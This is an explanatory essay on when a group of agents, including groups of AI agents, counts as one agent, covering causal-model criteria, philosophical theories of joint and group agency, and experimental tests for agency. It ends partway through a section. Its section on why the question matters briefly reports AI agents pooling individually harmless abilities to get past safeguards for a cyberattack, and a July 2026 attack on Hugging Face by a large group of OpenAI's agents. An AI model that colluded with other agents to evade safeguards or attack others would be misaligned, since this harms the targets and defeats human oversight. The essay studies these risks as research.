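# When a group of agents counts as one agent: causal criteria for collective agency

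## What it means for a group to count as one agent

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to act as a single agent, with goals that belong to the group. An agent is a system whose behaviour one can predict well, even when its circumstances change, by supposing that it pursues a goal. People often talk about groups this way, saying that a country wants a port or a company is pursuing a new strategy. They find such sentences useful even if they doubt that a country has wants in the way a person does. Philosophers have long argued about when this kind of talk is literally true. The question has recently become practical for computer scientists, because organisations now run many AI agents side by side (mostly language models that plan, use tools and act on the results), and it is often unclear whether a set of them is behaving as many agents or as one.

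A company is the easiest case because it has a board, accounts and procedures for reaching decisions. If a government taxes one of its products, an outsider who supposes that the company wants profit can guess that it will raise the price or drop the product, without knowing who sits on the board. A shoal of fish has no such structure, and models of collective behaviour produce its shapes from simple rules about near neighbours, yet it turns away from a predator as one body. An improvising jazz band may have no leader either, but when the pianist changes key, the others follow and the piece stays coherent. A group of three AI agents might be repairing a large program, with one writing code, one testing it and one assigning the work. If someone switches off the tester, another agent takes over the testing and the repair gets finished, it begins to look as if the group has the repair as a goal.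 If the remaining two instead carry on as before and release untested code, perhaps the repair was only ever the goal of the person who set the task.

On the behavioural view, a group is one agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does when someone changes its parts or its surroundings. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take this view in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* and state it mathematically, by requiring that a simpler causal model with one agent in the group's place reproduce the group's responses. The condition about change matters most because calling a system goal-directed is a claim about what it would have done in different circumstances, which can't be settled by a record of what it actually did.

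Many philosophers require more of an agent than predictable behaviour. Christian List and Philip Pettit, for instance, require a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. Jørgensen and colleagues offer rational, goal-driven behaviour as a starting point rather than a full account of agency. Their criterion applies at any level of description, so a company and its employees can all be agents at once.

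The philosopher John Searle illustrates the contrast with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*. Rain begins to fall on a park, and the picnickers all run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make exactly the same movements as dancers, in a piece composed for that park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Searle held that the difference is in their minds, since each dancer has an intention of the form "we are running to the shelter", which the picnickers lack. On the behavioural view, an observer can look for the difference from outside. If the rain stopped, the picnickers would slow down, while the dancers would presumably keep running because the piece requires it.

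### Cooperation, coalitions, shared goals and collective intelligence

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with collective agency, and each can occur without it.

Agents cooperate when they adjust what they do for each other's benefit or for a result they both want. Two neighbours who lend each other tools cooperate, but this gives an outsider no way to predict what "the pair" would do if one of them lost a job. Conversely, a group can pass the behavioural test in some respects with hardly any cooperation. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group to which people might ascribe agency although its members have different objectives. In a textbook competitive market, each trader pursues their own gain, yet the quantity traded is the one a single planner would choose to maximise the traders' combined gains, and it changes as the planner's choice would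 when production costs rise.

A coalition is a set of agents who agree to act jointly because of what each expects to gain. Game theorists have models of which coalitions will form and what they can achieve, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that these models do not address whether a coalition is a unified agent. Three parties may form a government to divide the ministries, then vote as they please on everything the pact leaves open. Predicting how the government will respond to an event the pact does not cover then requires predicting each party separately. Groups can also move together without any agreement, as a shoal of fish does when it turns.

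Shared goals are the most tempting substitute. Searle imagined a class of business graduates who have all absorbed Adam Smith's doctrine of the invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interest, and each believes that the others intend the same. They have a common aim and they still do not act together. (Here the behavioural answer may part company with Searle's. If Smith was right about the market that the graduates go on to join, their joint conduct could pass a predictive test that their intentions fail.)

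People can also act together without a common purpose. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together, each side for reasons the other rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a graduate student doing rocket research that the United States funds to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and does not care who wins. If the country is an agent at all, the student does not need to share its goal.

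A group's beliefs can likewise differ from its members' beliefs, contrary to the simplest account, on which a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in which every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how people would respond. Polling the members in private would be a poor way to predict what the department will serve at its next dinner.

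Collective intelligence, finally, concerns how well a group solves problems. A fairground crowd shows it when the average of its guesses comes close to the true weight of an ox, but the crowd is not pursuing a goal as a group. A committee that keeps to a foolish plan, and finds a new way to carry it out whenever the old way is blocked, is a better candidate for a collective agent but a poor example of collective intelligence. A group's performance can also come largely from its members' individual abilities. In *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools* (Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini, 2018), shoals of two freshwater species navigated a noisy light gradient. The tetras outperformed the golden shiners, which the paper attributes to the individual tetra's better sense of the gradient. A group's high score is therefore weak evidence of group-level agency. Usage varies, though, and *Bringing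 AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) ties collective intelligence to agents coordinating towards a system's overall goals, which is much closer to collective agency.

### Causal models and games

To describe precisely what the group does when someone changes things, we need a way to write down what depends on what. A causal graph is a drawing in which each point stands for a variable, something that can take different values, and each arrow points from a cause to its direct effect. For the picnickers, one arrow points from the rain to whether Anna runs and another from the rain to whether Ben runs, but no arrow connects Anna's running and Ben's.

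A structural causal model adds a rule for every variable that determines its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Anna's rule might be that she runs if it rains, unless she happens to have an umbrella.

Such a model lets one separate observation from intervention. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other rules alone, whereas observing a value changes only what one should believe about the other variables. Seeing Anna run is a reason to expect that Ben is running too, because her running is a sign of rain, but paying her to run on a dry day reveals nothing about Ben. With groups of AI agents, it is constantly easy to mistake correlation for influence. Copies of one language model that receive the same instructions will tend to do similar things, so one cannot infer from matching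 actions in a log that any copy influenced another.

A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for an agent. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent uses expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses. It is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility with everything else held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others. A causal game is a causal model that contains decisions and utilities. Mechanized models also include the policies themselves as variables.

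Jørgensen and colleagues use a small game to show how these ideas relate to collective agency. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both always receive the same payoff. Suppose, for example, that two software agents must each save their work in an old file format (0) or a new one (1). The new format is better, but mismatched files are useless.

| | Second agent: old | Second agent: new |
|---|---|---|
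| **First agent: old** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent: new** | 0 | 2 |

Each agent's best response is to use the same format as the other. If the second agent uses the old format, the first gets 1 by matching and 0 otherwise, and if the second uses the new format, the first gets 2 by matching and 0 otherwise. The same holds with the roles reversed. Leaving aside agents that choose at random, the game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both use the old format and one in which both use the new. Both agents would prefer the new format, but if both are using the old one, neither can do better by switching alone.

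A single agent that replaced the pair and made both choices for the same payoff would compare the four entries in the table and pick new and new. This one-agent model has only one solution, while the two-agent model has two. The one-agent model therefore does not correctly describe the pair, which does not count as one agent even though its members have identical goals.

An observer could miss this. If both agents keep choosing the new format, a record of their choices fits both models equally well, however long it is. Suppose somebody intervenes and cuts the payoff for matching on the new format from 2 to 0.5. A single agent would switch to the old format at once and get 1. The pair may well stay with the new format, because each agent still gets 0.5 by staying and would get 0 by switching alone.

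How the agents reason about each other also matters. If each agent assumes that the other will respond to its choice with a best response, both choose the new format in the original game. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the one-agent model does describe the pair correctly under this kind of reasoning. They suggest that such alternatives to plain best response may be particularly relevant for AI agents, which may deal with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters.

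### Why the question matters

For AI, the worry is that a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, which checking the members one at a time would miss. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of agents that combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, includes "emergent collective agency" of this kind among the failures to expect where agents from many organisations interact on open networks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, envisages fully automated corporations that solve problems beyond any single member. It leaves open how much a group of near-identical language models would gain from working together, since human groups owe part of their advantage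 to having different specialists. These are mostly claims about what could happen. A group can also fail without being an agent. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* warns that large systems can deadlock even when each agent is safe on its own, and competing agents can use up a common resource that all of them need. The distinction affects the remedy because a collective agent, unlike a deadlock, can be expected to try another route to its goal when engineers block one.

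Accountability requires an agent that can be blamed. Many people pursuing their own small projects may together severely damage the environment without any of them intending it, and they may be too loosely connected to count as a group that intends it. Corporations, by contrast, do answer for their acts as groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats them as the standard example of collective agency in law, but notes the objection that a collective's agency is only the sum of its members' agency. A loose population of AI agents is harder to hold accountable. Open networks may have no authority that issues identities, and Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can then misbehave and return under a new identity. People also tend to look for a ringleader, and this temptation arose in practice when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI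 company Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that the most visible leader of such a collective may not be the main source of what it did. A causal test could help correct misplaced blame, but it would not by itself settle whether the developer, the operator or anyone else should pay for the damage.

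## Philosophical arguments for and against group agents

Philosophers disagree about what a group would need to be an agent, and whether such an agent could cause anything that its members do not already cause. Several of the best-known theories of joint action address neither question, because they explain joint action by what goes on in individual minds.

### Acting together without a group mind

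Suppose Anne and Bob together carry upstairs a table that is too heavy for either of them alone. In the 1980s, Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller explained such cases by what each person intends and believes. Anne intends to do her part. She believes that they can get the table upstairs, that Bob intends to do his part, and that Bob also thinks the task is possible. If the same is true of Bob, the two have what Tuomela and Miller call a we-intention.

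Searle devised his business graduates as a counterexample to Tuomela and Miller's account, since they meet its conditions without acting together. He concluded that "we intend" is a basic attitude that no combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people can produce. On his view, a person could have this attitude even if she mistakenly believed that others were acting with her.

Michael Bratman explains shared activity in terms of ordinary intentions that fit together. To paint a house together, Alice and Bill must each be committed to the joint activity, respond to what the other intends, and have detailed plans that do not conflict with the other's. If Alice insists on red, Bill insists on blue and both know it, they are not sharing an activity in Bratman's sense, even if the house gets painted. Their plans can differ as long as they are compatible. If Alice wants cheap paint and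 Bill wants to buy from a particular shop, they can buy cheap paint from that shop. Stephen Butterfill objects that these conditions are too strict, because very young children act together before they understand much about other minds.

Margaret Gilbert argues that what people owe each other is essential to acting together. If two people have agreed to go for a walk and one leaves without a word, the other has a right to complain, and neither can call off the walk alone. Gilbert says that such a commitment makes them a "plural subject", which comes close to a group agent. David Velleman asked how two minds could arrive at a single decision, and suggested that they can do so through speech. If Anne says "I will go if you will" and Bob answers "then I will", their remarks together settle the matter for both.

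Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden object for a different reason to explaining joint action by individual intentions and mutual beliefs. In many games, players in a Nash equilibrium meet the proposed conditions for joint action because each intends to play their own part and expects the others to play theirs. Mutual betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma would therefore count as a joint action. Gold and Sugden propose instead that members of a team ask "what should we do?" and then do their part of the answer. They note that 40 to 50 percent of participants in prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate, which standard reasoning about self-interest does not predict.

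Team reasoning would also show in behaviour. In the file-format game, two team reasoners would respond to the cut in payoff as a single agent would, by switching to the old format together. An observer who could change the payoffs would therefore have some evidence of how they reason without access to their minds.

### Ludwig's reading of group talk

Kirk Ludwig thinks that even sentences about group action refer only to individual agents. His argument begins with an ambiguity. "We sank a boat" can mean either that each of us sank one or that each of us contributed to a single sinking. The second reading requires only one event with several agents, not a further agent called "we". Ludwig extends the analysis to organisations by appealing to roles. When a chief executive signs a contract, her signature counts as the company's because other people accept that someone in her position acts for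 them.

If Ludwig is right, the way people talk about groups can't establish that group agents exist. His analysis leaves open whether assuming that a company has goals would help an outsider predict which contracts its chief executive will sign. Most of the argument for group agents is about this kind of explanation.

### Beliefs and goals that belong to the group

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set out three conditions for agency: representation, motivation and a capacity to act on both. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they regard these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. The conditions are functional, meaning that a state counts as a belief because of what it does. If a company, which has no brain, raises production whenever its sales forecast goes up, the forecast functions for the company roughly as a belief does for a person,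 and a profit target may function as a desire. List and Pettit have in mind organisations such as firms, trade unions, governments, churches and universities. People waiting at a bus stop do not qualify, since they have no shared store of information or aims that guides what they do collectively.

Peter French located a corporation's agency in its internal decision structure, which consists of its chart of who reports to whom and its rules for what counts as a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that every action begins with a member and that the corporation only carries out, and to some extent shapes, what members intend. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* recounts his later, sharper objection that beliefs and purposes literally exist only in conscious minds. In his view, we can speak as if a company had them, either because it resembles a person in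 some way or because the law treats it as one.

Daniel Dennett would have drawn a less sharp contrast between real and "as if" beliefs. A person playing a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from physics (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). In practice, she asks what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from it. The behavioural view of collective agency applies the same standard to groups. To show what one would miss without the intentional stance, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict from physics alone every movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They would fail to see that the broker could have placed the order in many other ways with the same effect on the market.

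List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that many people will find Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter. List treats successful explanation from the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive but is not what makes them able to. On List's view, a system could therefore be usefully and widely predictable from the intentional stance without being an intentional system, which is hardly possible on Dennett's definition.

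Dennett also held that one should credit a system with no more intelligence than one needs to make sense of its behaviour. Groups have difficulty meeting this standard, because an explanation in terms of their members is nearly always available. If a group believed exactly what most of its members believed on each issue, there would be little reason to speak of the group's beliefs as well. List and Pettit's best-known argument is that a rational group cannot generally form its beliefs this way.

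### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) starts from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A court must find a defendant liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q). Three judges each reach a consistent view, and the court decides every question by majority vote.

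| | p | q | p and q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Second judge | yes | no | no | yes |
| Third judge | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

Two of the three judges think that there was a valid contract, and two think that the defendant did what such a contract forbids. Only one judge thinks both, so only one thinks that the defendant is liable. If the court adopts all the majority views, it holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable. An outsider who treated the court as a single rational judge, and who knew its findings on the first two questions, would wrongly predict that it would find the defendant liable.

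The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and drawing the conclusion from them, in which case the defendant loses, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case the defendant wins. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because a group must risk either irrational judgments or judgments that ignore the majority view on some issue.

The problem does not come from any peculiarity of majority voting. List and Pettit consider every procedure that turns the judgments of two or more people about p, q, "p and q" and its negation into judgments for the group. They ask for the group's judgments to be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts, as far as that is on the agenda). They then place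 three conditions on the procedure:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's view has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

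Their theorem is that no procedure meets all of these requirements.

The table is enough to prove the result for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group must treat any two propositions with the same number of supporters alike. In the table, p, q and "not (p and q)" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q" because it has rejected "not (p and q)". Closure then requires it to accept p, which it has already rejected. List and Pettit prove the general case in an appendix.

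A group can avoid the impossibility result by giving up one of the requirements. It gives up anonymity if it lets one person decide, or if its directors can overrule the members when their votes conflict. It gives up systematicity if it votes on premises and derives its other judgments from them. It can also give up universal domain if its members' views are similar enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. Majority voting then gives the same judgments as the person in the middle holds, so the group's judgments are consistent because that person's are.

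Giving up completeness usually leaves too many questions undecided. List and Pettit's result guarantees that a group settling three questions will be consistent if it accepts only what more than two thirds of its members support. Under this rule, three judges must be unanimous. The judges in the table disagree on every question, so the court would have no view on the contract, the breach or the defendant's liability.

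Most organisations cannot accept inconsistency in their collective judgments. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that professes a purpose will meet the discursive dilemma and will have to impose reason on its judgments as a group. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority of members may well oppose those cuts, but if the party follows every majority, its commitments will be inconsistent. It has to let its earlier decisions constrain the new one, or revise them. Pettit thinks that groups which do this become subjects with intentions of their own.

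### How far the theorem supports group agents

A group's views can therefore differ greatly from those of its members. In another of List and Pettit's cases, the three owner-employees of a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the device is effective and two think the loss of pay is bearable, but nobody thinks all three. Each employee therefore opposes the sacrifice. If the group decides each premise by majority vote and accepts the conclusion that follows, it adopts a plan that every member rejects.

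List and Pettit infer that a rational group's view on a question cannot in general be a function of what its members think about that question. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, they argue that the group's judgments still depend entirely on its members, but that the group's whole set of judgments depends on the members' whole sets, rather than question by question. To know whether the company will give up the pay rise, one has to know what the employees think about the danger and the device, because polling them about the pay rise itself would give the wrong answer.

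The theorem rules out a simple issue-by-issue correspondence between a group's judgments and its members' judgments, but it gives no reason to think that an explanation in terms of members must fail. Anyone who knows all the members' judgments and the procedure can calculate the group's judgments exactly. The employees' odd decision, for example, follows from nine votes and a rule. Systematicity is also open to doubt. List and Pettit themselves call it the more controversial condition, although later theorems reach similar results by replacing it with other conditions. Real committees also may not follow any fixed rule, since their members bargain, defer to each other and change their minds during the meeting.

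Strategic voting further favors explaining the court's findings in terms of its members. Suppose the court votes on premises, and the second judge, who believes that the contract was valid but that there was no breach, cares a great deal about sparing the defendant. He can vote that the contract was invalid. Only the first judge then supports p, the proposition that the contract was valid, so the court rejects it even though two of its three judges believe it. An observer who treated the court as a single mind weighing evidence would look for something that had changed its mind about the contract and find nothing, because the explanation is what the second judge wants. If he stopped caring about the verdict, the court would find on the same evidence that the contract was valid.

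This does not refute List and Pettit, because in many groups members vote honestly or have no strong interest in the result. But a good procedure alone cannot settle whether a given group is an agent. One has to check whether the group's judgments change with the evidence and its earlier commitments, or with the private stakes of the people who vote. Critics raise a similar doubt about single language models. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which makes it unclear whether any stable state functions as a belief. List agrees with those who think the question is largely empirical.

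### Is anything left for the group to cause?

Suppose a ferry company will close a route if at least five of its nine directors vote to do so, and seven do. A clerk then writes to the port, the managers reassign the crews and the last ferry sails. People say the company closed the route. But the votes, the letter and the managers' instructions seem to have been enough to close it, so it is hard to see what the company itself could have added.

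The objection adapts an argument about the mind associated with Jaegwon Kim. If a pattern of firing neurons is enough to raise my arm, my intention to raise it seems to contribute nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the argument's principle as the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Kim's version concerns properties at two levels. One property supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does, as a company's decisions may supervene on what its members do. If the lower-level property is sufficient for an effect, the principle excludes the higher-level one as a cause.

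The principle of causal exclusion applies to a group's members as well as to the group. Directors have brains, so the principle would rule out any influence by their intentions for the same reason that it rules out influence by the company. An individualist who believes that directors cause things by intending them therefore needs an objection that doesn't depend on causal exclusion. Perhaps the best one is an argument from economy, which holds that directors, unlike neurons, have beliefs and goals of their own, so the group's supposed goals compete with explanations of the same kind.

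Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit replied to the exclusion problem with the idea of a program explanation. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules strike the glass where it breaks. The water's temperature ensures that some molecules or other will hit the glass hard enough to crack it, although the temperature itself does not push on anything. In this sense, the temperature programs for the crack. The company's decision likewise ensures that somebody will write to the port. If the clerk were ill, her deputy would do it. From the decision we can therefore learn that the letter would have gone out anyway, which we could not learn from watching the clerk. But on Jackson and Pettit's account, the lower-level causes still produce the effect, so a critic who thinks that only the members bring anything about can accept all of this.

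List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further and argue that higher-level causes can be causes in the full sense, if to cause something is to make a difference to it. On their account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G when two things hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, G is present.
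2. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

They illustrate the account with a drug that cures patients at regular doses of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking more than 50 did not, because other patients take 100 and stay ill, and neither did taking exactly 150, because patients who take 200 also recover.

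The vote on the ferry route has the same structure. If one of the seven directors had voted the other way, the route would still have closed, so the fact that exactly these seven voted for closure did not make the difference. The board's decision did make the difference, because the route closes whenever at least five directors vote for closure and stays open otherwise. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause, the board's decision, excludes the lower-level one, the votes of that particular coalition.

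Now suppose the vote was five to four and nothing could realistically have changed the four opponents' minds. If any of the five had changed sides, the route would have stayed open. The board's decision and this particular coalition of five then both make a difference, so the exclusion principle is false in this case. Whether a lower-level cause competes with the higher-level one therefore depends on the particular group, here on the size of the majority and how firm the opponents were.

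List and Menzies give a parallel case from neuroscience. Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded single neurons in a brain region where monkeys encode plans to reach for things. A program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same rate, so many different patterns of neural activity can underlie the same intention. The reach depends on the intention much as the closure of the route depends on the decision, whoever voted for it.

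The difference-making account, like other counterfactual theories of causation, has long had trouble with backups. If a clerk writes and sends a letter to a port, she plainly seems to have caused the port to receive it. But if the relevantly similar situations include one in which she is ill and her deputy writes instead, the account implies that her act made no difference. List and Menzies keep mostly to simple systems and leave overdetermination aside. Organisations have many backups, so the theory is least secure in some of the cases where groups look most like agents. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two further objections to the account and offers an alternative, which leads him to question whether the exclusion principle is false for difference-making.

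I don't expect either side to win this part of the dispute, because "cause" can mean producing an outcome or making a difference to it, and the two usually go together. The clerk and the managers produced the whole outcome, but the company's decision has at least as good a claim as they do to have made the difference. Somebody who wants to keep the ferry route needs to know what makes a difference. Bribing the clerk would be useless, while a subsidy that changed the board's decision would work.

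List and Menzies's reply, if it succeeds, removes an obstacle to group agency but does not show that the company is an agent. A traffic jam delays an ambulance regardless of which cars are in it, yet nobody considers it an agent. Showing that a group is an agent requires evidence that it responds to changes as something with a goal would. Their definition of a cause also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar, and different choices give different causes. Causal models can make this choice explicit by listing the interventions for which a simple description must match a detailed one, which is the idea behind causal abstraction.

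### What a behavioural criterion leaves out

Those who side with Velasquez think consciousness is the most serious omission. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China linked by radio, with each person doing the work of one neuron, so that together they reproduced the organisation of a human mind. Many people find it hard to believe that the nation would feel pain. If they are right, a group could behave exactly like an agent without experiencing anything. Dennett and List can accept this, since neither requires an agent to have experiences, and Jørgensen and colleagues explicitly treat the group as a black box. The disagreement then matters mainly when something else depends on consciousness, as moral responsibility may.

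On Gilbert's theory, one walker is entitled to protest when the other leaves. An observer can record that she protests and predict that she will protest again, but the observer's model also omits her entitlement to do so. Two strangers who fell into step by chance might behave in much the same way for a mile, and one might even be annoyed when the other turned off, but she would have no grounds for complaint.

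Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves, object to the observer's role. They require an agent to set its own boundary, to have norms that come from its need to keep existing, and to actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. On these grounds, Xabier Barandiaran and a colleague conclude that current language models are not agents, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* reports. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, applies the requirement of individuality to groups and asks what makes a group an individual that can act. Before a behavioural test, somebody has to choose which set of people to test, such as the nine directors, the directors with their staff, or the combined staff of two rival ferry companies. A company partly sets its own boundary by hiring and dismissing people and keeping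 a list of who belongs. For a looser group, the observer may be the only one who draws a boundary.

A defender of a behavioural criterion can answer that a badly chosen set will usually fail the test. The staff of two rival companies, for example, do not respond to changes as one agent would. But if we can attribute any goal we like to the set, the test is too easy to pass. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as rational if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally. Such a description of the ferry company would never make a false prediction, because it would be compatible with anything the company did.

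## Causal tests for a single agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter test by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

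Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips to the opposite side. In a version with slightly different odds, the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right otherwise. A mouse that heads left gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and one that heads right gets it with probability 0.35. A hungry mouse that knows the odds therefore heads left. A clockwork toy that always turns left does just as well, and nobody could tell from a record of their turns which one was after the cheese.

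If the cheese moves so that it is on the right with probability 0.8, the mouse learns to head right and again succeeds 65 percent of the time. The toy still turns left, so its success rate falls to 35 percent. If instead the cheese stays on the left but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four, its best policy is to head away from the cheese. An observer who thought that the mouse simply ran towards the smell would wrongly predict that it heads towards the cheese.

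Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment and the finished policy generally does not. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights also usually stay fixed after training, but a model can read in its instructions that the rules have changed and act accordingly. Whether this counts as a new policy or the old policy applied to new information depends on how one draws the causal model.

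### Changing the rules and changing one event

Moving the cheese for good is a different intervention from moving it once, after the mouse has settled on a policy. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) expresses this difference by adding a mechanism variable for every ordinary variable, or object variable, in a game. For the mouse, the object variables are the direction it chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are its policy, the chance of slipping and the odds of the cheese being in each place. An arrow from those odds to the policy means that the mouse adapts its policy to them. Arrows between mechanism variables can form a loop, because each player's policy can depend on the other's, but arrows between object variables cannot.

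Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that agents know about when they choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. Their job-market example shows how much this distinction can matter. A worker, either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring software can detect only whether the worker has a degree. Getting a job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while getting a degree lowers it by 1 if the worker is hard-working and by 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

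Suppose a quarter of workers are hard-working. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, all the hard workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires 40 percent of graduates and nobody else. If the government sends everyone to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm's hiring software still hires 40 percent of graduates. If the firm knows about the plan when it chooses its policy, it can no longer learn anything about an applicant from a degree. Hiring everyone would lose it 0.75 per applicant on average and rejecting everyone would lose it 0.25, so it hires nobody. A test for agency has to use changes that the firm can find out about, because an agent can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about.

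### Battle of the Sexes and the problem of ties

Because policies can depend on each other in a loop, a mechanized model may have several solutions. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together. The first prefers the opera and the second prefers football, but each would rather join the other than go alone. The first number in each cell is the first person's payoff.

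| | Second person: opera | Second person: football |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First person: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each person's policy is a probability of choosing the opera, x for the first person and y for the second. The first person can expect 2y from the opera and 1 − y from football, which are equal when y is 1/3. If y is higher, her only best response is to choose the opera for certain, and if y is lower, her only best response is football. The second person can expect x from the opera and 2(1 − x) from football, which are equal when x is 2/3. The game therefore has three Nash equilibria: both choose the opera, both choose football, or they randomise with x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. When they randomise, they meet with probability 4/9, and each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than either would get by agreeing to the other's preferred event.

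Whether the model includes the randomised equilibrium depends on how it handles ties. When y is exactly 1/3, the first person is indifferent, so every x is a best response. Hammond and colleagues describe policies with rationality relations, which can allow several policies in the same situation. Here the relation allows every x, including 2/3, so the randomised equilibrium counts as a solution. Jørgensen and colleagues use functions, which return exactly one policy for each situation, and they require only that this policy be a best response. If the first person's function breaks ties in favour of the opera, it returns x = 1 when y is 1/3. The second person's only best response to x = 1 is y = 1, so the randomised equilibrium is not a solution. It is a solution only if the first person's function returns exactly 2/3 at her tie and the second person's returns exactly 1/3 at his.

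Jørgensen and colleagues list three solutions to the model, but with any other tie-breaking rule it has only two. The mistake is harmless in this example. But their criterion for collective agency requires two models to have matching sets of solutions, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could in principle change whether a group passes.

The randomised equilibrium also shows why an experimenter should hold other people's policies fixed. Suppose the first person's payoff from an evening together at the opera rises from 2 to 4. She is now indifferent when her companion chooses the opera with probability 1/5, so in the new randomised equilibrium he chooses it less often, while she still chooses it with probability 2/3. Someone who watched the pair reach this new equilibrium might conclude that he responds to her payoff and she does not. If the experimenter instead holds the companion's probability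 at 1/3, she responds by choosing the opera for certain.

### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms that together connect experiments on a system to a diagram of the game its agents are playing. Algorithm 1 finds the causal graph. To learn whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second changes. Doing this for every pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, gives all the arrows in the graph.

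The algorithm then separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse adapts its policy both to the ice and to the odds on the cheese. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse's chance of cheese to be the same wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means. An arrow from the mechanism of some variable to a policy is "terminal" if it passes two checks:

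1. The policy still responds to that mechanism when the experimenter has cut off the variable's effects on everything further along.
2. The policy stops responding when the experimenter has cut off the effects of the decision itself.

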